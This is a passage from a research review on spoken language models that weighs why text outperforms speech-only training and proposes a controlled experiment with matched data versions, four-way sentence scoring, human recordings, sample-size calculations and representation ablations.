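Scaling curves based on pJSD, like those of Ramapuram and colleagues, therefore need to be paired with a measure of the words, such as the perplexity of transcripts. Speech quality also needs its own measures, since the models with a text stream matched the speaker's voice less closely and got lower ratings for sound quality.

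### Missing knowledge or convenient units

One possible explanation for all these results is that text supplies knowledge that recordings lack. A text model has trained on far more words than any speech collection contains, including encyclopaedias and explanations that nobody reads aloud. The other is that text supplies convenient units. The recordings may contain the same facts, but a model learns them more easily when each word looks the same every time.

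The evidence on grammar and everyday vocabulary suggests that text helps because its units are more convenient to learn from, not because it adds content. Matched text controls learn from transcripts of the same recordings, so they have no additional content, yet they do better than speech-only models on most tests. Models that start with a text model's weights already have plenty of grammatical knowledge, but their sBLIMP scores stay at around 55–60%. GSLM2 scored over 70% without text because its units were better. In the study of generated speech, both kinds of model had the same starting weights, and the extra text was only a transcript of the same recordings, so it can't have added facts. It probably let the model use the language knowledge it already had.

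A model can also have trouble using what it knows when the input is speech. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?*, studied text models with a speech encoder attached, which answer questions about recordings in writing. They found that the vectors for speech and for the matching text were only weakly similar, even in models that did well on standard tasks. They made the two more similar by training their own model to produce one speech vector per transcript token and to bring each vector close to the matching token. Even so, on one set of language tasks the model scored 53.3% with speech and 70.4% with text. This gap remained although the speech encoder came from Whisper, which had learned from transcripts.

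For low scores on inference, missing knowledge looks like a better explanation than inconvenient units. Higuchi and colleagues trained a text control on transcripts of 60,000 hours of audiobooks, and it scored only 54.6% on sSC even though its units were perfectly convenient. Moshi and SpiRit-LM, which had text weights and text in their training, scored about 61%. Pythia scored 76.2% on the written stories after training on roughly 300 billion tokens of text, whereas 60,000 hours of audiobooks amount to about one billion. Better units would help a speech-only model learn more from those hours, but they can't supply everyday knowledge that the recordings don't contain.

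## Experiments that could settle the question

Poor speech units, unequal computation, missing knowledge and unfair tests may each explain part of the gap between speech-only and text models. A study that controls for only one of these cannot rule out the others. This section proposes an experiment that controls for all four. Most of its parts come from published studies, but the scoring rule and the combination of parts are suggestions that need to be tested in a pilot.

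### One set of recordings in five versions

Researchers would use 600, 6,000 and 60,000 hours of the audiobooks that Higuchi and colleagues trained on. At each size, they would train five language models of about equal parameter count from random weights, one on each of five versions of the same recordings.

| Version | What its score shows | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | What the words alone can teach | Done at all three sizes |
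| Phonemes without spaces or punctuation | The cost of losing spelling and word boundaries | Done on other text, by Goriely and colleagues |
| The same phonemes with pauses and final tones | How much intonation helps | Begun on other text |
| Output of a speech recogniser | The cost of transcription errors | Done at 6,000 hours |
| Speech units | The cost of learning from sound itself | Done at all three sizes |

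Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison of six versions of one set of recordings, but at a single size. The third version in the proposed experiment adapts the phoneme text described in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026), which has marks for phrase breaks and for a rising or falling tone at the end of a sentence. The breaks in that text come from an automatic analysis of the sentence's grammar, so they give the model some of the knowledge that a grammar test should measure. In the proposed experiment, the marks would show where the speaker in the recording actually paused or raised their pitch.

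The researchers would report how much computation they used to train each model. At each model size, they would also train one extra text model with as much computation as the speech model, to check whether more computation improves the text model's results.

### Scoring sentences in sets of four

The main test items would come in sets of four, as in LongTail-Swap. Take two openings and two endings:

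- $a_1$: "The strategist near the door", $a_2$: "The strategists near the door"
- $b_1$: "analyzes the data", $b_2$: "analyze the data"

Two of the four combinations are grammatical. The score for the set is

$$\Delta = \log p(a_1b_1) + \log p(a_2b_2) - \log p(a_1b_2) - \log p(a_2b_1),$$

and the model gets the set right if $\Delta$ is above zero. Guessing gives 50%. Since $\log p(ab) = \log p(a) + \log p(b \mid a)$, the probabilities of the openings cancel:

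$$\Delta = \log\frac{p(b_1 \mid a_1)}{p(b_1 \mid a_2)} + \log\frac{p(b_2 \mid a_2)}{p(b_2 \mid a_1)}.$$

Each fraction compares the same ending after two different openings. An ending that is long, rare or oddly pronounced gets a low probability after both, so these features mostly cancel, and there is no need to decide whether to divide by length.

Suppose a model gives "analyzes the data" a log-probability of −41 after the singular opening and −43 after the plural one. It gives the shorter "analyze the data" −39 after the singular and −38 after the plural. A direct comparison after the singular opening favors the ungrammatical "analyze the data", because −39 is higher than −41. Using all four scores gives the correct result, $\Delta = 2 + 1 = 3$, because each ending is more probable after the opening it agrees with.

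Some items, such as a real word paired with an invented one, don't split this way. For these, every model's total log-probability, including the text models', would be divided by the duration of the recording.

Researchers have to fix the scoring rules before they see the results, because the choice of rule can change how the models rank. Hsu, Tseng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation*, using pairs from *Salmon* (2024) in which one recording changes its voice, mood or background partway through. Among other rules, they tried scoring only the half-second after the change instead of averaging over the whole recording. The new rules agreed better with listeners' ratings of the models' own speech (a correlation of about 0.8, against 0.64 for the usual average), and the best model closed 83% of the gap to the human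 score. A half-second window suits a sudden change of voice but could miss the effect of a wrong verb if that effect comes later, so the right rule may differ between tests.

### Human voices

Most spoken tests of grammar and story comprehension still use synthetic speech. As recently as October 2026, *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* used one synthetic voice for its StoryCloze test, following earlier work.

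Speakers would read only the grammatical sentences, because they would probably hesitate over an ungrammatical one such as "The strategists near the door analyzes the data". The researchers would then cut each recording before the verb and join the halves in all four combinations. The grammatical combinations would use halves from two different readings, so that all four recordings contain a join. Every first half ends with "near the door", so the sound just before the join is the same each time.

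Editing both versions equally has a precedent in *ProsAudit, a prosodic benchmark for self-supervised speech models* (2023). De Seyssel, Lavechin and colleagues removed the original pauses from professional radio news recordings and inserted a 400-millisecond pause into both versions of each sentence, at a natural place in one and an unnatural place in the other.

Ten thousand sets need 20,000 grammatical sentences, each read twice. At three seconds per reading, that is about 33 hours of speech, or 50 minutes from each of 40 speakers. Every contrast would be audible as well as visible in print, and the target words would range from very rare to very common in the training transcripts.

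A speech-only model trained on French would serve as a check on the recordings. It should score close to 50% on English agreement, and if it doesn't, the recordings contain some cue unrelated to English grammar. This is a real possibility, because de Seyssel and colleagues found that models trained on French beat chance at recognising natural pauses in English.

Human listeners would take the same test, to provide a ceiling and to expose bad items. In one test by De Seyssel and colleagues, the two versions of each item differed in whether a pause fell between two words or inside one. Native listeners got only 60.4% of these pairs right, while the two best models got 71.2% and 73.3%. Listeners may have scored lower because both versions sounded unnatural and the instructions didn't ask them to attend to words, rather than because they know less about words than the models do. The proposed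 experiment would keep a kind of item only if listeners do well on it. Five listeners for each of 1,000 sets would be enough to estimate a ceiling of around 90% to within about two points.

### Stories that need inference

The inference items would use the same scheme with two situations and two outcomes. For example, "Maya left the milk on the counter all weekend" and "Maya bought fresh milk this morning" could each be followed by "She poured it down the sink" or "She poured it over her cereal". Both outcomes are on topic in both situations, so a model couldn't pick the right one by topic alone.

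The text control barely beat chance on Spoken StoryCloze, so a pilot with a separate text model would first find a difficulty level at which that model scores between about 65% and 90%. The pilot should select kinds of story rather than individual items, because keeping only the items a text model gets right would favour text models in the final comparison.

Newer spoken inference tests exist, but speech-only models can't take them as they stand:

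- *Afrispeech Semantics* (2026) plays a recording and gives a written statement, which the model has to classify as supported, contradicted or left open by the recording. It includes speakers with different accents.
- *SpeechR* (2025) tests factual, procedural and moral reasoning. Its speech is synthetic, made from existing text datasets, and its multiple-choice answers are written.
- *MMSU* (2025) has 47 tasks, including sarcasm and reasoning from intonation, for models that follow instructions. Kim and colleagues describe it as mostly real speech.

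Researchers could instead record the written statements and answers and compare probabilities. This would put the test in spoken form, but the material would still come from text. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) identifies the scarcity of reasoning data that originated as speech as a main obstacle, and finds that most work uses a synthesiser to convert text tests to speech.

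### Items that only a listener can get right

In *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025), an actor read sentences whose meaning depends on which word is stressed. Listeners chose the intended meaning 92.6% of the time, and 89.6% of the time on a second set with four speakers. Most existing speech models scored near chance, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 77.5% and 72.7% on the two sets. The paper's own model, trained further on synthetic examples of stress, reached 86.2% and 87.6%.

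The answer options are written, but they could be spoken instead if each test item were a set of four, with two stress patterns each paired with two possible next sentences. For example, a speaker says "I didn't take your book", once stressing "I" and once stressing "book". "Your brother took it" fits the first version, and "I took your pen" fits the second. A text model reads identical words in both cases, so its $\Delta$ is exactly zero and it can only guess. A speech model that uses stress can do better than chance.

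The same test works for question intonation. "Yes, an hour ago" is a better reply to "She left" spoken with a rising tone, and "Oh, that's a pity" is a better reply when the tone falls. The text versions must have no question marks. Sentences like "Did she eat" don't work here because their word order already marks them as questions.

These items would need new recordings. *ProsodyLM* (2025) uses 300 sentences, each read by four speakers who emphasise different words, which is a good start but too small. Even less material exists for word stress, as *Prosodic ABX* (2026) uses only 15 English noun-verb pairs with the same sounds but different stress. The audiobooks that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis studied include 390 texts read by more than one person, but different readings of a novel rarely change what a sentence means.

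A low score on these items could come from the speech units or from the language model. Higuchi and colleagues say that their system does not explicitly preserve intonation, and removing repeated units also discards how long a sound lasts. The researchers should therefore first train a probe to see whether the units record stress at all. If they do not, the failure comes from the units rather than the language model.

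### How many items a 2-point difference needs

When two models take the same test, only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong reveal a difference. Let $u$ be the share of such items and $d$ the true difference in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the number of items is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, u}{d^2}.$$

If the models score 80% and 78% and make their mistakes independently, the share of items that exactly one of them gets right is $u = 0.8 \times 0.22 + 0.2 \times 0.78 = 0.332$, and the number of items needed to detect the difference, $n$, is about 6,500. If they tend to fail on the same items, $u$ might be 0.2, and about 3,900 items would be enough. By the same formula, the existing spoken test, with 1,871 stories, can reliably detect only differences of about 3.7 points or more between models that score near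 80% and make independent mistakes.

That calculation treats each model as fixed, but a retrained model gets a slightly different score. Higuchi and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 1.04 points on sBLIMP when they retrain both the encoder and a small language model. With $k$ training runs of each kind of model, the requirement becomes

$$\frac{u}{n} + \frac{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_t^2}{k} \le \left(\frac{d}{2.8}\right)^2,$$

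where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$ are the standard deviations for the speech and text models. If $\sigma_t$ is 0.4 points, which is a guess based on retraining the language model alone, the results are:

| Training runs of each model | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | no number is enough |
| 3 | 35,000 |
| 4 | 17,000 |
| 8 | 9,400 |

A study with one run of each model can't reliably detect a 2-point difference, however long the test is. Eight runs of each model and 10,000 sets for each ability would be a sensible target. Recordings of one set in several voices count as one set, and sets made from the same template count as fewer than their actual number.

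Eight runs are feasible at the smaller sizes. Training eight GSLM2 models on 6,000 hours of speech takes about 40% of the computation of training one on 60,000 hours, and one encoder takes 18 hours to train on 16 processors. Most teams could probably train only one or two models on 60,000 hours, so they should claim only larger differences at that size.

### Removing information inside the model

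The direct way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is to delete that information and see whether the model's choices change. Higher test scores would not show what information a model uses, and probe scores are a poor guide to it, as Agarwal and colleagues found with text models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis point to studies in which audio models represented tone of voice but did not use it in their answers.

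For agreement, the researchers would average a speech-only model's vectors at the word before the verb, separately for singular and plural subjects. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $u$ that represents number. While the model processes the test sentences, they would replace each vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u,$$

which removes whatever part of $h$ lies along that direction. If the model relies on it, agreement scores should fall towards 50% and scores on word meaning should hardly move. Removing a random direction, or one that separates men's from women's voices, should do much less. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may store number in several places.

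Word form needs a different procedure. Researchers would subtract the average vector for each short run of sounds, as Huo and Dunbar did, but at one layer at a time, and then let the language model continue from what is left instead of training a probe on it. In early layers, the subtraction should hurt performance on all the items, because a model has to identify a word before it can use its meaning. If subtracting at some later layer no longer affects the meaning and inference items, the model has turned the sounds into something else by that layer. Running the same test on the model trained on phonemes would show what to expect from a network that does learn meaning.

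Higuchi and colleagues say their analysis is limited to comparisons and probes, but they have already trained the text and speech models at three sizes. LongTail-Swap has many sentences with common and rare words. Yosha and colleagues and de Seyssel and colleagues have tested human listeners on natural recordings of stress and pauses. These studies don't include grammar and story items in human voices, repeated training runs at every size, or speech-only models choosing between meanings that depend on stress.

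### What each position predicts

Accuracy alone can't separate all four positions, so researchers should also compare which items the models get right. If two models each score 80% and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on about 68% of items ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). Researchers can then check whether a speech model and a text model exceed that figure by as much as two text models do. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made this kind of comparison for word emphasis and found that their text systems agreed with one another on 94.0% of words, though each matched the correct label on only 82.0%.

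| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech models learn what text models learn, less efficiently | Better units bring the speech model close to the phoneme model, and the two succeed on mostly the same items | Scores become similar, but on different items, or the gap in grammar and meaning survives every improvement in units |
| Speech alone will not get there at any practical budget | The speech model needs a growing multiple of the phoneme model's data from one size to the next, above all for inference | The multiple stays constant or shrinks, and extrapolation puts the data needed within existing collections |
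| Speech models learn mostly the sound and form of words | The speech model is close on words but far behind on meaning and inference, and subtracting word form damages its meaning scores at every layer | It matches the phoneme model on meaning and inference, and its meaning scores survive the subtraction in later layers |
| Real structure emerges from sound, and text is the wrong yardstick | The grammar gap shrinks with audible contrasts in human voices, the speech model wins on stress and intonation, and removing number damages agreement | The grammar gap stays as large with fair items, or the model guesses on stress and intonation although its units record them |
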